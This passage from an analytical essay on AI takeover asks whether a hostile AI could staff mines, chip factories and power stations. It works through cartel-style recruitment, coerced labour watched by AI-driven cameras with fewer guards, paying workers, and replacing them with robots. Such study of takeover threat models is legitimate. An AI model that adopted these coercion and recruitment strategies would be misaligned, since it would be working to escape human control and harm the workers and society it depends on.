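An AI that recruited as well as the cartels could easily find Cotra's thousand workers, but it would only just reach the bottom of Lee's range. If the cartels have twice as many members as estimated, the total rises to about 22 million, still well short of a hundred million.

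These totals assume that any worker can do any job anywhere. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 80,000 employees. If the AI recruited 0.29% of them, it would have about 230 people, too few to run the company's factories. At a Chilean mine with 1,000 workers, the same share would be about three people. The AI could move recruits to where it needed them, but it could not quickly turn ten million random people into miners, electricians and chip engineers.

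Dependence on suppliers makes it harder to keep a factory running. If a factory depends on 20 suppliers, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping enough staff to operate, the chance that all 20 do is only about 12%. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers would help, but a cartel has much less of this problem because it can buy its phones, trucks and food from people who would never join it.

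The calculation may also underestimate the AI's chances. It is based on how many people join a violent employer, but most of the workers an AI needs already have the right jobs. They run power stations and mines for ordinary companies, mainly to serve other people, and the AI would only have to keep enough of them from leaving. Someone who would never join a cartel might stay at a power station out of habit, or because their own town needed the electricity. Cartel membership is therefore a reasonable guide to how many people would knowingly take new jobs with the AI, but it doesn't tell us much about how many would quit the jobs they have.

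### Instructing, watching and replacing workers

An AI could take the method of the German assembly lines much further. Those lines had to be planned in advance, and frequent changes to the armaments programs disrupted them. An AI could break an unexpected repair into simple steps when it came up and talk someone through them. If almost any fit adult could then replace a technician who quit, technicians would lose much of their power to stop production.

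This would also mean the worker needed to take less care, because the AI would decide which valve to turn and the worker would only turn it. By Fenoaltea's reasoning, that makes the job better suited to coercion. But a frightened beginner can still drop things, and one who wanted the AI to lose could deliberately turn the valve slightly too far and blame nerves.

Cameras would make that riskier and would reduce the number of guards needed. At one guard for every 20 workers, ten million forced workers would need 500,000 guards. If the AI did the watching and guards only responded when it called them, one guard for every 500 workers might be enough, which would be 20,000 guards. Both ratios are guesses, but early in a conflict the AI might be able to find 20,000 armed people but not 500,000.

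Robots would reduce the number of workers an AI would have to guard or persuade, though so far they have mostly taken the more predictable jobs. Amazon has more than a million in its warehouses, largely for moving goods. In June 2026, Cotra estimated that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots were being built, and agreed that they were not yet very useful. Robots are quickly becoming more dexterous, however. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household tasks that seemed beyond them, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had robots doing most of them. But people still assemble most car wiring by hand, because loose cables move in ways that machines handle badly.

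If this pattern continues, the last human jobs may be awkward ones, such as finding a fault by touch behind a panel at a remote substation. The remaining workers would be few, but skilled, scattered and hard to supervise. In the earlier model of a worker's choice, people who are very hard to replace also have a selfish reason to refuse. Cotra imagines that the remaining jobs would be simpler, and that anyone could do them by following instructions through an earpiece. The optimist's case is much stronger if those jobs are mostly repairs.

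A smaller workforce would be much cheaper to attract with wages. An AI with $100 billion a year for wages could pay 50 million people $2,000 each, which would attract few technicians in rich countries. The same budget would pay 10,000 people $10 million each.

A walkout by human workers could still do serious damage long after machines could run everything by themselves, though badly. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "parity" as the point when removing the AIs from a sector would slow it down more than removing the people. Even then, people would probably be better at many important tasks. Removing the people would not raise output until a later stage, "supremacy". She expects AI research to reach these stages before the physical production of AI does.

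Cotra also warns that nobody will easily notice when AIs become barely able to do AI research alone, because no company would hand the work over while AIs were still so bad at it. It would probably be just as hard to notice when AIs could first run power stations and chip factories alone. People considering a walkout would not know whether it could still stop the AI, and the AI might not know either.
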